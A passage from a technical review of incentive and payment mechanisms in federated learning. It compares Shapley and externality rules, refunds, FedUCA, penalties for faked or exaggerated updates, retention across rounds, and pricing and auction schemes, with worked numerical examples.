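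Tying accuracy to contribution also helps with tasks that no holder would attempt alone. If ten holders each paid about 0.04 per sample, none would train a model alone, because even the best number of samples would cost more than the resulting accuracy is worth. Under this scheme, they could each supply about 22 samples and reach an accuracy of 0.86. However, it is also stable for nobody to contribute, so the coordinator may need to start the project with some data of its own.

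When the coordinator doesn't know data holders' costs, it has to actually give high-cost holders a worse model. Otherwise a low-cost holder could claim high costs, contribute less and still get the full model. Low-cost holders then end up better off than they would be alone, and they receive this information rent as model accuracy.

Withholding accuracy is harder in federated learning than in this analysis, where holders send their data to a server. In federated learning, holders receive the current joint model in every round they train, so one that takes part near the end already has almost the finished version. The coordinator would also have to limit what it sends out during training. *Aequa* (Tastan et al., 2025) gives each participant a narrower or wider version of the network depending on its contribution, and extends the method to work during training as well.

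If a hospital contributed too little, its patients would bear the penalty. The analysis also treats every sample as equally useful to every holder, which is rarely true for hospitals.

### Payments that add up to zero

Members can instead all receive the full model and settle up in money. Under a budget-balanced rule, the payments add up to zero, so the coordinator neither earns nor spends anything on them. Murhekar, Song and colleagues (2025), in *You Get What You Give*, designed a rule of this kind that uses Shapley values:

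payment to a holder = its Shapley value − value of the joint model to that holder

or, in symbols, pᵢ = φᵢ − aᵢ. The Shapley value φᵢ here divides the total value of the model to all the members. For the three clinics, that total is 3 × 400 = 1,200, and what each clinic's data add to it, averaged over the joining orders, gives these payments:

| Clinic | Shapley value | Value of joint model | Payment | Gain over training alone |
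|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 612.5 | 400 | 212.5 | 387.5 |
| B | 425 | 400 | 25 | 285 |
| C | 162.5 | 400 | −237.5 | 52.5 |

C pays 237.5, which the coordinator passes on to A and B. The last column is each clinic's Shapley value minus its communication cost and the value of its own model. C still gains by joining, though much less than A or B.

*Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design*, by Alkarmi, Chen and Liu, compares this Shapley rule with an externality rule, adapted from the economics of public goods. (An externality is an effect that one party's choice has on others.) In words, the externality rule is

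payment = cost of the holder's own samples − (value to it of one more useful sample × useful samples it has access to)

In symbols,

pᵢ = γᵢsᵢ − β × xᵢ / (1 + xᵢ)^(β + 1)

Here γᵢ is the holder's cost per sample and sᵢ is the number of samples it contributes. The number of useful samples, xᵢ, is the holder's own samples plus everyone else's weighted by their relevance to it. The formula assumes that a model is worth 1 − (1 + xᵢ)^(−β) to the holder, where β, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly value responds to data.

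When the holders are identical, each receives its cost per sample multiplied by the difference between its own contribution and the average. If three holders with a cost of 1 per sample contribute 150, 100 and 50, the first receives 50, the second receives nothing and the third pays 50. Each then has a net cost of 100.

To find the amounts, each holder proposes a contribution for every member and a price for every member's data. The procedure prevents any holder from influencing the prices it faces, and it requires that at least three holders benefit from each holder's data. Alkarmi and colleagues leave to future work an algorithm that would let holders reach the result step by step.

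### Too much data under the Shapley rule

Holders choose how much to contribute once they know the rule, and the two rules lead to different choices. Suppose that three identical holders each value a model at 1,000 × (1 − 1 / (1 + samples)) and pay 0.3 per sample:

| Arrangement | Samples per holder | Value of model | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training alone | 57 | 983 | 17 | 966 |
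| Externality rule | 33 | 990 | 10 | 980 |
| Shapley rule | 67 | 995 | 20 | 975 |

The externality rule leads to the best contributions for the group. Under the Shapley rule, each holder collects twice as many samples and ends up 5 worse off. The Shapley value averages over joining orders, so part of it credits a holder as if it had joined first, when there were no other data and each sample made a large difference. That credit makes it worth collecting samples that add little to the full group. Alkarmi and colleagues prove that the Shapley rule never gives the best total when every holder contributes something but less than its maximum.

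A coordinator that earns money from the model might welcome the extra data. In that case, it should be the one to pay for them.

### When joining leaves a member worse off

Alkarmi and colleagues measure each member's reason to join by the gap

Δᵢ = uᵢ − vᵢ

where uᵢ is the holder's net benefit from joining, after all payments and costs, and vᵢ is the most it could get by training alone. If the gap is negative, the coordinator can close it with an upfront payment of −Δᵢ. A holder with a gap of −30 needs 30 before it will join.

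When all the holders have the same costs and equally relevant data, the gap is never negative under either rule. When their data differ, the Shapley rule can drive away a member that the others would benefit from. Suppose two hospitals have already collected their data, so that only the value of the models matters:

| Data used | Value to hospital D | Value to hospital E |
|---|---|---|
| D's only | 200 | 10 |
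| E's only | 180 | 200 |
| Both | 210 | 205 |

Training together is worth 415 in total, compared with 400 if each hospital trains alone. But D's data are of little use to E, while E's data could almost replace D's own. D's Shapley value is 122.5, the average of 210 if it joins first and 35 if it joins second. The joint model is worth 210 to D, so D has to pay E 87.5. D would do better to train alone and keep 200, so its gap is −77.5.

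An upfront payment of 77.5 would keep D in. E could afford it, since the rule leaves E with 292.5 instead of 200. But this would undo most of the payment the Shapley rule required, and if E refused, the money would have to come from outside.

The externality rule avoids this problem when nobody's data harm anyone else:

1. The rule refunds a holder's sample costs, so the holder's net benefit depends only on how many useful samples it has access to.
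2. A holder that trains alone and chooses its best number of samples has a net benefit given by the same formula, with only its own samples counted.
3. The result of the formula never falls as the number of useful samples rises.
4. At the best contributions for the group, each holder has access to at least as many useful samples as it would collect alone.

A rule with this guarantee doesn't always give more to holders with more useful data. In one simulation by Alkarmi and colleagues with three holders whose data differed in relevance, the externality rule gave one holder 139% of its Shapley value and another 80%. A hospital in the second position might well object, even if both holders were better off than alone.

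Alkarmi and colleagues also tested the rules in real training, with three holders that each had 400 images of handwritten digits, spread evenly over the ten digits. At a cost of 0.001 per image, all three stayed in under both rules, and accuracy and total net benefit were similar. At 0.01, the Shapley rule made some holders better off leaving. If they stayed anyway, the Shapley rule gave slightly higher accuracy, but the externality rule gave a higher total net benefit. The externality rule's advantage was larger when they left.

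These departures are odd, because in theory nobody should want to leave when the holders are alike. Contributions under the Shapley rule kept changing during the test, and measured accuracy doesn't follow the smooth curve that the proof assumes, so the holders may never have reached the theory's stable point. With three holders and three random seeds, the test is weak evidence about which rule would keep more members in practice.

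### Members whose data harm the others

A member's data can make the joint model worse for the others, for example when hospitals record data under different clinical protocols or a holder adds heavy noise for privacy. Under the externality rule, a holder gains by joining only if its data help the other members on balance. If its data harm them, the rule's charge makes joining worse for the holder than training alone, so it chooses to stay out.

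The Shapley rule also takes account of what the others' data do for the holder. Alkarmi and colleagues simulated three holders with data that were fully useful to each other and a fourth with data that ranged from harmful to slightly helpful. The fourth holder had a reason to stay in these cases:

| Effect of the others' data on the fourth holder | Externality rule | Shapley rule |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly harmful | If its data help the others | Even if its data do the others mild harm |
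| None | If its data help the others | If its data help the others |
| Slightly helpful | If its data help the others | Only if its data help the others by more than a certain amount |

In the first row, the Shapley rule compensates the fourth holder for the harm the others' data do to it, which can be enough to keep a mildly harmful member in the coalition. In the last row, the rule charges the fourth holder for the help it gets, which can make a member leave even though its data are slightly useful.

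Both rules require the coordinator to know how relevant each holder's data are to every other holder. A coordinator that has measured this can also refuse a harmful applicant directly or place it in a different coalition.

### Refunding the cost of samples

Holders that want the joint model can also label more data than necessary when nobody coordinates them. Procaccia and colleagues illustrate this with two holders, which could be clinics that each see mostly a different condition. Suppose 2% of each clinic's patients have the other clinic's usual condition, and both clinics need a model that recognises both conditions. If each labels one record, they will have an example of both conditions 96% of the time. But if one clinic labels nothing, the other must label about 50 records on average to find one with its rarer condition. This arrangement is stable because the clinic that labels nothing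 already has the examples it needs, and the other can't get them with fewer records.

Procaccia and colleagues have a coordinator decide how many samples each holder should supply. To do this, the coordinator needs to know what each holder's data are like, which is private. Each holder therefore reports summary statistics, such as how often two candidate models would disagree on its cases. The coordinator already knows the cost per sample, for instance because a labelling contract fixes it. It then pays

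payment = cost per sample × samples assigned + a constant

The refund cancels the holder's costs, so its only remaining interest is getting a model that is accurate enough on its own data. An honest report guarantees such a model, while a false one might not produce it and can't increase the payment after costs.

Other payments would give holders a reason to lie. If a sample costs a holder 2 and the coordinator paid 3 for each extra one, the holder would misdescribe its data to be assigned more samples. If the coordinator paid only 1, the holder would misdescribe its data to be assigned fewer. The payment therefore has to rise by exactly 2 with each sample, whatever the other holders do.

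The uniqueness proof covers two holders and payments that depend on a holder's own report only through the number of samples assigned. Other, more complicated payments might lead holders to report honestly too. The proof also requires the coordinator to use an approximate plan with enough slack that everyone still gets an accurate model if one sample is added or removed.

These refunds don't add up to zero, so someone has to fund them. A research funder or the model's eventual users could pay, or the coordinator could make the constant negative, which turns it into a membership fee. Suppose two hospitals would each need 100 samples to train alone, each sample costs 2, and the joint plan assigns each hospital 30 samples. The refunds come to 120, and a fee of 60 from each hospital would cover them. Each hospital would then spend 60 in total, instead of the 200 it would spend alone.

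A holder will generally accept a fee up to what it would have spent on training alone. But the coordinator can't base the fee on the holder's report of that amount without giving the holder a reason to lie, so it may have to guess. If the fee is too high, the coordinator loses holders that could train cheaply alone, and if it is too low, the coordinator needs outside money.

### Changing the weights instead of paying

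FedUCA, the method that Yashwanth and colleagues propose, uses no money at all. It changes how much each holder's update counts in the joint model, because a model that gives more weight to a holder's update usually works better on that holder's data. A round works like this:

1. The coordinator sends each holder the joint model and the weight that the holder's update had in it.
2. The holder subtracts its own part to recover the model that the others made, then tests blends of that model and its own on held-out data.
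3. It fits a curve to the results and sends the coordinator the curve's three numbers, along with the lowest accuracy it will accept.
4. The coordinator chooses new weights that bring as many holders as possible up to the accuracy they asked for, or close to it.

Suppose the joint model's accuracy for one holder, in per cent, is 60 + 50r − 40r², where r is the holder's weight. With ten holders and equal weights, r is 0.1 and the accuracy is 64.6%. If the holder can get 70% from its own model, it rejects the joint one at that weight, but it would accept any weight of 0.25 or more. The weights have to add up to 1, so the coordinator could satisfy at most four such holders at once. Payments in money would not have this limit, because the coordinator can pay one holder more without making the model worse for another.

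FedUCA also builds in a safety margin. The coordinator draws up several sets of weights, mixes them in random proportions, and checks that a holder's average accuracy across the sets is high enough. Because the curve bends downwards, accuracy at the average weight is higher than this average. In the example, weights of 0.1 and 0.5 give accuracies of 64.6% and 75%, which average 69.8%, while their average weight of 0.3 gives 71.4%.

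Yashwanth and colleagues tested FedUCA with holders that reject any joint model that doesn't beat their own. Between 51% and 54% of holders took part, depending on the image data set and how unevenly the data were spread. Plain federated averaging kept 11% or fewer. These are the accuracies of the joint models with the more uneven data:

| Data set | Plain averaging | Averaging after five compulsory rounds | FedUCA |
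|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.6% | 47.7% | 66.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) | 53.3% | 77.6% | 83.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.1% | 33.5% | 42.5% |

Averaging after compulsory rounds, known as a warm start, is the fairer comparison because it avoids the early collapse in participation. With less uneven data, FedUCA beat the warm start on CIFAR-100 by only 1.2 points. The lead also depends on how holders decide. When Yashwanth and colleagues gave every method the same simpler acceptance rule on CIFAR-10, FedUCA reached 48.1% and the warm start 47.1% with the more uneven data. With the less uneven data, FedUCA reached 67.0% and the warm start 47.7%.

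Yashwanth and colleagues argue that a coordinator would need money or legal authority to make holders take part in the five warm-start rounds. A consortium could write the rounds into its contract, though, which may be easier than running FedUCA.

Choosing the weights matters more for accuracy than mixing several sets of them. With a single set of weights, FedUCA reached 63.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 3.1 points below the full method, even though participation fell from 53% to 29%. Accuracy may have fallen so little because the coordinator keeps using each absent holder's last update.

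FedUCA assumes that holders report honestly, but a holder can ask for a higher accuracy than it needs in order to get a larger weight. Yashwanth and colleagues tested what happens on CIFAR-10 if every holder does this:

| Exaggeration | Holders taking part | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 66.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 1.3% | 10.8% |

An accuracy of 10.8% is about as good as guessing. The experiments did not include a case where one holder exaggerates while the rest stay honest, which is when the temptation to exaggerate is strongest. Honest reports seem more likely among a few hospitals that expect to work together for years than among firms that join for a single project.

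A smaller weakness is that each holder draws its curve using the other holders' models from the previous round, which makes the curve slightly too optimistic. When holders instead judged the joint model they received, participation on CIFAR-10 fell to 40% and accuracy to 58%.

FedUCA also models data holders as having no costs and caring only about accuracy. Yashwanth and colleagues leave computing and communication costs for later work. In their auction example, the same participation would cost between about 520 and 680, but those bids cover costs that FedUCA leaves out. A hospital that has to pay engineers and lawyers wouldn't join for a model that is barely better than its own.

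### When access is enough

Access to the joint model is enough payment for a data holder if the model's value to it exceeds that of its own model by at least the cost of joining. Small clinics with little data are the clearest case. Hospitals as large as those Burkhart and colleagues studied would probably need money as well.

A coordinator has to pay phone and sensor owners in cash however good the model is, because taking part gives them no extra access that they value. It also has to pay for any data it wants beyond what the members would collect for their own purposes.

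To see whether the group can cover that cash itself, the coordinator can add up the most each member would pay to join, counting the cash a member needs as a negative amount. For the three clinics, the total is 175 + 260 + 290 = 725. If a fourth member has no use for the model and asks for 100 to take part, the total falls to 625, so the clinics could easily pay the 100 between them. If the total is below zero, or below the coordinator's own costs, the group needs an outside funder or should not form.

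The members also have a reason to understate what access is worth to them. If C claims that the joint model is worth only 150 to it, the most it appears willing to pay drops from 290 to 40. The coordinator can check part of this claim by testing C's own model against the joint one, but only C knows how much it earns from better predictions.

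## Paying for useful updates, round after round

A fair price gives a data holder a reason to join, but not necessarily to train. If the coordinator pays only for taking part, the easiest way to earn the money is to send something that looks like an update. The holder can return the model it received, lightly disguised, or send random numbers or an update computed from a much older version of the model. It can also train properly and then distort the result, to hide its data or to pull the joint model towards its own needs.

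Suppose the coordinator pays A 220 and B 140, as under the high-pay schedule, and B fakes its update. If the joint model is then no better than A's own, its benefit is 200. The coordinator spends 360 on payments and 40 on communication, so it loses 200, when it would have broken even had B sent a real update.

### Tests and fines

Suppose a round of honest training costs a phone owner 6, a fake update costs 1, and the coordinator pays 10. Honest work leaves a profit of 4 and faking leaves 9. The coordinator can test each update, refuse to pay for those that fail, and take a fine out of a deposit. Let q be the chance that a fake update fails the test, and e the chance that an honest one does. Honest work is at least as profitable as faking if

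(q − e) × (payment + fine) ≥ cost saved by faking

In this example, faking an update saves the data holder 5. If there is no fine and the test never rejects honest updates, the coordinator has to catch half of the fakes to deter faking. With a fine of 40, it only has to catch one in ten.

Honest holders also pay fines when the test wrongly fails their updates. If one honest update in ten fails, the owner loses 50 in each of those rounds, and its average profit falls from 4 to −1. It would then refuse to join, so large fines suit only tests that rarely fail honest work.

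### Measuring what each update adds

The most direct test of an update's usefulness is to compare the joint model's accuracy with and without it, on data that nobody trained on. Suppose accuracy is 72% with updates from holders A, B and C, 66% without A's, 70% without B's and 73% without C's. A's update added 6 points, B's added 2, and C's took away 1. At 30 per point, the coordinator would pay A 180, B 60 and C nothing.

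Paying each holder by how much accuracy drops without its update catches most fakes, since a copy of the old model adds nothing. But it can underpay honest work. If two hospitals have nearly the same patients, leaving out either one barely changes the accuracy, so both earn almost nothing even though losing both would hurt it. A holder with rare cases earns little if the test data contain few such cases. The method also requires the coordinator to see each holder's update separately, which it can't do in systems that protect privacy by showing it only the sum of all updates.

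A coordinator without test data can pay holders for agreeing with each other. Suppose it asks them to label public photographs of cats and dogs. The two animals are equally common, and honest models are right 90% of the time. Two honest models give the same photograph the same label 82% of the time. A fake model that always answers "cat" matches an honest one half the time, so paying for plain agreement would reward it too. Correlated agreement fixes this by subtracting how often the two models' labels match on different photographs, which is 50% for either pair. The honest holder then scores 82 − 50 = 32 points, and the holder with the fake model scores 50 − 50 = 0. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement* applies this idea to federated learning.

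Holders can defeat such a rule by agreeing in advance on what to answer. The rule can also penalise a hospital that disagrees with the others because it alone has seen a certain condition. Paying for similar updates instead of similar answers carries the same risk, since Li and colleagues found in experiments that the most opposed pairs of holders often improved the model most.

### Charging for exaggerated updates

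Holders can gain by distorting their updates even if each one wants only an accurate model for itself. Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues (2024), in *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, give an example with four holders and a model that consists of a single number, x. The holders' losses are

x², (x − 1)² + 1, 3(x − 2)² + 2 and (x − 0.5)² + 3

Honest training settles at x = 1.25, where the average loss is lowest. If the holder with a loss of x² triples its updates, training settles at about 0.94 instead. Its own loss falls from 1.56 to 0.88, while the loss of the holder that wants x to be 2 rises from 3.69 to 5.39.

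Their remedy is a charge at every training step:

charge to a holder = C × (squared size of its update − average squared size of the others' updates)

The size of an update is its length as a vector, and C is a constant that the coordinator chooses. A negative charge means the holder receives money. The charges always add up to zero, so the coordinator has no reason to manipulate them. It can calculate them from the updates alone.

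Suppose there are three holders, and the other two send honest updates with a squared size of 4:

| What the first holder sends | Squared size | Charge to the first holder | Charge to each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| An honest update like the others' | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| The same update, tripled | 36 | 32C | −16C |
| An honest update from unusual data | 9 | 5C | −2.5C |
| Nothing | 0 | −4C | 2C |

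Chakarov and colleagues prove that a holder's best choice is close to honesty if everyone else is honest. The proof needs several assumptions:

- Each holder sends the result of a single training step, without further training between uploads.
- Each holder's loss is a smooth bowl with one lowest point, which is not true of neural networks.
- A small change in the model can change a holder's reward only by a limited amount.
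- A holder can multiply its update by 1 or more and add random noise, but it cannot shrink the update.

Getting closer to honesty requires a larger C. Halving the allowed distortion doubles it.

The limit on a holder's total payment rises as the holders' data differ more, and falls as more holders join. If the differences stay the same, doubling the number of holders halves the limit. If the differences grow in proportion to the fourth root of the number of holders, halving the limit takes four times as many holders. Large groups need smaller charges because one exaggerated update has less effect on a larger average.

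Chakarov and colleagues tested the charge on recognising handwritten characters, judging the sentiment of tweets and predicting the next character in Shakespeare. For each task they combined hundreds or thousands of small data sets into three larger ones, one per holder. One holder exaggerated its updates by multiplying them by up to 3, and the other two were honest. Without a charge, exaggerating improved that holder's result, though only marginally for the tweets. Once C was large enough, exaggerating made the holder worse off. The charge also worked with federated averaging, and when the coordinator took the median of the updates instead of their average. With the median, exaggerating had less effect even without the charge.

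These tests are encouraging because they used neural networks, which violate the proof's second assumption. But only one holder was dishonest at a time, and Chakarov and colleagues could compare results for several values of C. A coordinator has to choose C before knowing how much holders could gain by cheating.

The last row of the table shows a bigger problem. A holder that sends nothing receives money, because the proof rules out shrinking an update. The charge therefore has to be combined with a test of usefulness. Honest holders with unusual data also pay the charge, so they will add its expected amount to their minimal prices.

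### Holders who misstate how much data they used

Doshi, Kesari and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivize Contribution and Learn Parameters Too*, study holders that can misreport both their updates and the number of samples behind them. To get holders to use all their data, they propose

payment to a holder = β × (its samples − average samples of the others)

These payments also add up to zero. Every holder uses all its data if β is larger than the cost of a sample plus any harm an extra sample could do to its own result. In one test on handwritten characters, ten holders had between 251 and 393 samples each, and β was set to 2. At that value, the formula pays the largest holder about 97 and charges the smallest about 219, even though the smallest contributed all its data.

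It could also lie. If it trained on 251 samples and claimed 393, it would be 284 better off. To prevent this, Doshi and colleagues design a different payment, which has two parts:

1. After each round, every holder reports what the new model is worth to it. Each holder's payment rises with the values that the others report, so a lie that spoils the model for the others also costs the liar.
2. A holder pays a penalty if the value it reports doesn't match the value implied by its other reports. The penalty is a large fixed sum plus the square of the mismatch. With ten holders that each value a model at between 0 and 100, a fixed sum of 1,000 is enough.

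No holder then gains by lying in any round, as long as the others are honest. But the coordinator has to work out what the model should be worth to each holder. In the experiments this depends on the model's loss on the holder's own data, and the coordinator never sees that data. The payments also no longer add up to zero. Doshi and colleagues cite a theorem by Green and Laffont that no scheme can be truthful, balance its budget and reach the best outcome at once. A coordinator that wants honest reports and full contributions therefore needs outside money.

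A simpler defence is the trimmed mean, in which the coordinator drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging. If five holders send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 50 for one parameter, the plain average is 10.84 and the trimmed one is 1.1. Doshi and colleagues tested this with between 2.5% and 20% of holders sending bad updates, and the total value of the model to the holders stayed close to its level without bad updates. Trimming doesn't stop the coordinator from paying for bad updates, and it also discards honest values that are unusually high or low.

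### Free-riding when updates arrive at different times

When the coordinator waits for every update, each round lasts until the slowest holder finishes. In asynchronous training, the coordinator merges each update as it arrives, so holders work from different versions of the model. A holder that downloads every version and never trains is then hard to tell from a slow one.

In *OPTION*, by Pan, Lu and colleagues, holders pay a fee for each download and receive a reward for each upload. The fee must be at least the cost of producing the same improvement by training. Suppose that cost is 8. A holder that downloads without training pays at least 8, so it saves nothing by free-riding. A holder that pays 8, spends 5 on training and uploading, and receives a reward of 14 makes a profit of 1. Holders have no reason to reveal the true cost of an update, so the coordinator estimates it from the gain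 in accuracy on test data.

The scheme has one budget for the whole run, which limits total rewards minus total fees. In the experiments, 80 simulated holders shared a budget of 40,000 over 200 rounds, or 2.5 per holder per round. OPTION led to at least 24% more valid updates than the next best scheme. It also left holders with better models on average:

| Data set | OPTION | Best rival scheme |
|---|---|---|
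| Handwritten digits | 93.4% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.7% | 73.3% |
| CINIC-10, a larger and harder set of photographs | 32.9% | 29.3% |

OPTION aims to meet its conditions over time but breaks them in some rounds. The coordinator may overspend in one round and make it up later. A holder may lose money in one round, and a real holder might not wait to see whether it recovers the loss.

### The condition for staying

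A holder decides whether to join by looking at the whole project, but it can leave after any round. What it has already earned or spent doesn't matter by then. At the start of round t, it stays if

remaining pay + remaining benefit > remaining cost

The remaining benefit is the finished model's value to the holder, minus the value of the model it could take away now. The condition can fail because costs rise, for instance when a hospital must renew an ethics approval, or because the model has stopped improving.

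It can also fail on schedule. Suppose a holder's costs are 15 a round, and the coordinator pays it 10 a round for three rounds. The holder keeps whatever version of the joint model it last received:

| Round | Pay | Value of the model so far | Increase in value | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 10 | 24 | 4 | 15 | −1 |
| 3 | 10 | 25 | 1 | 15 | −4 |
| Total | 30 | 25 | 25 | 45 | 10 |

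The holder would gain 10 from the whole project, so it joins. After round one, the remaining rounds offer it 20 in pay and 5 in benefit but would cost it 30, so it leaves with a gain of 15 instead of 10.

Real models often improve in this pattern, as Burkhart and colleagues' hospital models did. A coordinator that pays for each point of improvement makes the problem worse, because the pay and the benefit run out together. Late rounds may still be worth paying for if the holders who remain at the end shape the final model most, as Arputharaj and colleagues suggest.

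### When to pay

The coordinator can keep this holder without spending more. Each row below pays 30 in total, and the numbers show how much the holder gains by staying to the end instead of leaving at that point:

| Arrangement | Before round 2 | Before round 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 after each round | −5 | −4 | Leaves after round 1 |
| 30 at the end | 5 | 16 | Stays |
| 4, then 11, then 15 | 1 | 1 | Stays |
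| 10 after each round, with weaker models (worth 5 and 10) until the end | 10 | 10 | Stays |

Paying everything at the end gives the strongest reason to finish, but the holder has to trust the coordinator. If the holder sees a one in five chance of not being paid, it counts the 30 as 24 and leaves after round one, because 24 + 5 is less than 30. Wu, Amiri and colleagues (2024), in *Incentive-Aware Federated Learning with Training-Time Model Rewards*, argue that late payment itself drives holders away, since they bear costs throughout and expect timely rewards. They add that a project may have no clear source of revenue to pay from.

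Paying for each round as it happens requires less trust. The contracts designed by Tan and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues require every holder's expected payoff to be non-negative, and they cap the total the coordinator pays in any one round. If the payoff counts only money, the holder in the example needs 15 a round, or 45 in total. The holder then never has a reason to leave, but the coordinator pays 15 more than under the schedule that rises from 4 to 15. A cap on each round can also rule out rising payments. If the coordinator could pay this holder at most 10 a round, the holder would leave after round one, even though a total of 30 is enough to keep it.

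The coordinator can instead hold back the best version of the model, as in the table's last row. Wu and colleagues work this out in detail. In every round, each holder receives a model that combines its own update with a random selection of the others' updates. The share of the others' updates that it gets is

share = (its contribution / ceiling)^(1 − κ), up to a maximum of 1

The ceiling is the largest contribution that counts, and κ, between 0 and 1, sets how generous the coordinator is to small contributors. A holder that contributes a quarter of the ceiling gets 25% of the updates if κ is 0 and 50% if κ is 0.5, which is 5 or 10 updates when there are 20 other holders. The contribution can be a number of samples, a participation rate or a score for the quality of each update.

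However, the versions drift apart, and poor updates from small contributors also worsen the models of large ones. Wu and colleagues prove that no holder's model is guaranteed to reach the best possible quality unless everyone contributes at the ceiling. They restore the guarantee by sending each holder a common reference model with some probability in each round, but this gives holders less reason to stay. If that probability is 10%, a holder has an 88% chance of getting the reference model at least once in 20 rounds, and it could leave as soon as it does.

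*Strategic Incentivization for Locally Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2025) describes a scheme that uses tokens instead of money. After taking part in a set number of rounds, each holder must obtain and use an updated model. Its token balance is then back at zero, and it decides again whether to continue. The coordinator therefore has to meet the condition for staying over a short cycle instead of the whole project. In one version, groups of holders take turns sending updates, so each holder works less often.

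### Raising the price as the deadline approaches

Device owners arrive at different times, and *Dynamic Pricing for Client Recruitment in Federated Learning* (Wang, Zheng and Duan, 2022) gave an early analysis of how the price should change as they do. In its model, the coordinator first recruits for a while and then trains with the owners who accepted. At most one owner arrives in each time slot, and it accepts if the price covers its cost of training later. Data go stale during recruitment, so their value is multiplied by a number r below 1 in every slot.

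The best price rises by a factor of 1/r per slot. If r is 0.9 and the first price is 10, the next four are 11.1, 12.3, 13.7 and 15.2. The reasoning is as follows:

1. Owners' costs are equally likely to be anywhere from zero up to some maximum, so the chance that an owner accepts is proportional to the price.
2. The coordinator's expected spending in a slot is that chance multiplied by the price, so it is proportional to the price squared. Raising the price slightly therefore adds spending in proportion to the price itself.
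3. The coordinator gets the most for its money when an extra unit of spending buys the same useful data in every slot. This happens when the price is proportional to the value that the data will still have when training starts.

Longer recruitment brings in more data but leaves less time for training. If each training step takes long enough, the coordinator should recruit in only one slot. Wang and colleagues also show that, when owners with more data take longer to train, a coordinator that invites one type of owner should also invite every type with less data. Those owners will finish while it waits for the slower ones.

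In simulations, the total of payments and accuracy loss was always lower with the rising price than with the best fixed price, and the gap grew with the time available. The setup suited a changing price, though, because data lost half their value in every slot (r = 0.5). If data don't go stale, the formula gives the same price in every slot, so the advantage disappears.

The model also assumes that each owner arrives once, decides immediately and keeps its promise. A real owner who expected the price to rise would wait. One who had accepted 10 and then saw others get 15.2 for the same work might drop out before training began.

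### Learning the price from each arrival

In the setting that Xin and colleagues study with DaringFed, the coordinator updates the model after each holder that arrives and accepts. The coordinator doesn't know how much computing power the holder has, and the holder doesn't know how much network capacity the coordinator will give it. Both affect the holder's cost. In their simulation, with each quantity between 0.1 and 0.9, it is

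cost = (1 − computing power)² × (1.2 − network capacity)²

A data holder with a computing power of 0.5 has a cost of 0.12 if it expects a network capacity of 0.5, and 0.02 if it expects 0.9. The coordinator can therefore recruit this holder either by paying more or by telling it that the network has plenty of spare capacity. It can't tell every holder this, because the method requires holders' expectations to be right on average.

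The coordinator learns how holders respond by recording how often they accepted at each threshold of computing power. It adds a margin for uncertainty to each rate so that it doesn't give up on an option after a few refusals. The margin shrinks with more trials: with 2,000 holders, it is 28 percentage points after 50 trials and 9 after 500.

Xin and colleagues compared the full method with versions that left out parts of it. Each model trained over 2,000 arrivals:

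| Data set | Full method | Fixed reward | No information about capacity | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 88.4% | 86.9% | 87.6% | 83.4% |
| Clothing | 69.1% | 68.1% | 68.7% | 67.2% |
| Handwritten characters | 64.4% | 60.4% | 57.4% | 43.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.7% | 34.5% | 34.3% | 31.7% |

Changing the reward added 4 points on handwritten characters, but 1.5 or less on the other three. With synthetic data, the full method improved the coordinator's payoff by up to 12.6% by keeping out holders with little computing power or network capacity. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about projects in which owners of old phones have data that nobody else has.

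### Auctions that take earlier rounds into account

An auction in each round can adjust to changing costs, but choosing the best bids one round at a time may leave the model with too much data of one kind. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Term Client Selection for Federated Learning with Non-IID Data*, propose an auction for smart vehicles that tracks how many examples of each kind the model has trained on. If the model has trained on 900 photographs of cars, 400 of lorries and 100 of bicycles, it has 500 fewer of lorries than of cars and 800 fewer of bicycles, so a vehicle with many bicycle photographs gets a higher score. A vehicle's score falls each time it wins, which gives other vehicles a better chance.

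The coordinator uses a form of VCG auction, so each winner's profit equals what its participation adds to the total value after energy costs. Each winner also pays a deposit before training and gets a fixed reward only after it uploads. If a vehicle adds 8 to this total, spends 5 on energy and is due a reward of 30, its deposit is 17, because 30 − 17 − 5 = 8. After paying the deposit, the vehicle can get 30 for work that costs it 5, so it has a strong reason to finish the round.

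Nothing commits the vehicle to the next round, and the owner has to deposit 17 with a coordinator that might not pay out. The auction also plans for the long term only in how it treats the data, and it doesn't limit the coordinator's spending over the whole project. Without a limit, a VCG auction can cost more than the model earns, as it did for A and B. OPTION deals with that problem by setting a single budget for the whole run, but it has no deposits.

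In simulations, choosing vehicles by auction produced models 2% to 61% more accurate than other ways of choosing them, depending on the data set and the method it was compared with. The auction reached the target accuracy with 20% to 75% of the rounds and 32% to 87% of the energy that the other methods needed. These ranges are so wide that the benefit for a given project is hard to predict.

### Evidence on who stays

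All of these results on cheating, joining and leaving come from simulated data holders, whose costs the researchers chose and who accepted or refused offers by formula. Chakarov, Pan, Xin, Wang, Tan and their colleagues paid no real hospitals or phone owners in these experiments, so the results cannot show how many would stay after ten rounds or a year.

Records from running schemes would be better evidence, but these studies include no operator's payment terms or retention figures. The closest is a research programme Kuo and colleagues heard about that paid its clients, but the evidence from it concerns joining, not staying. A coordinator would need to know what an operator paid and when, how many holders remained at the start of each round, how many updates failed its checks, and why holders left, since higher pay won't bring back a hospital whose ethics approval has expired.

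A coordinator that tests prices on random groups of device owners could test payment timing in the same way. It could offer every group the same total, but pay some groups in equal instalments, some in rising instalments and some in one payment at the end, then count how many owners in each group are still sending useful updates in the last round.
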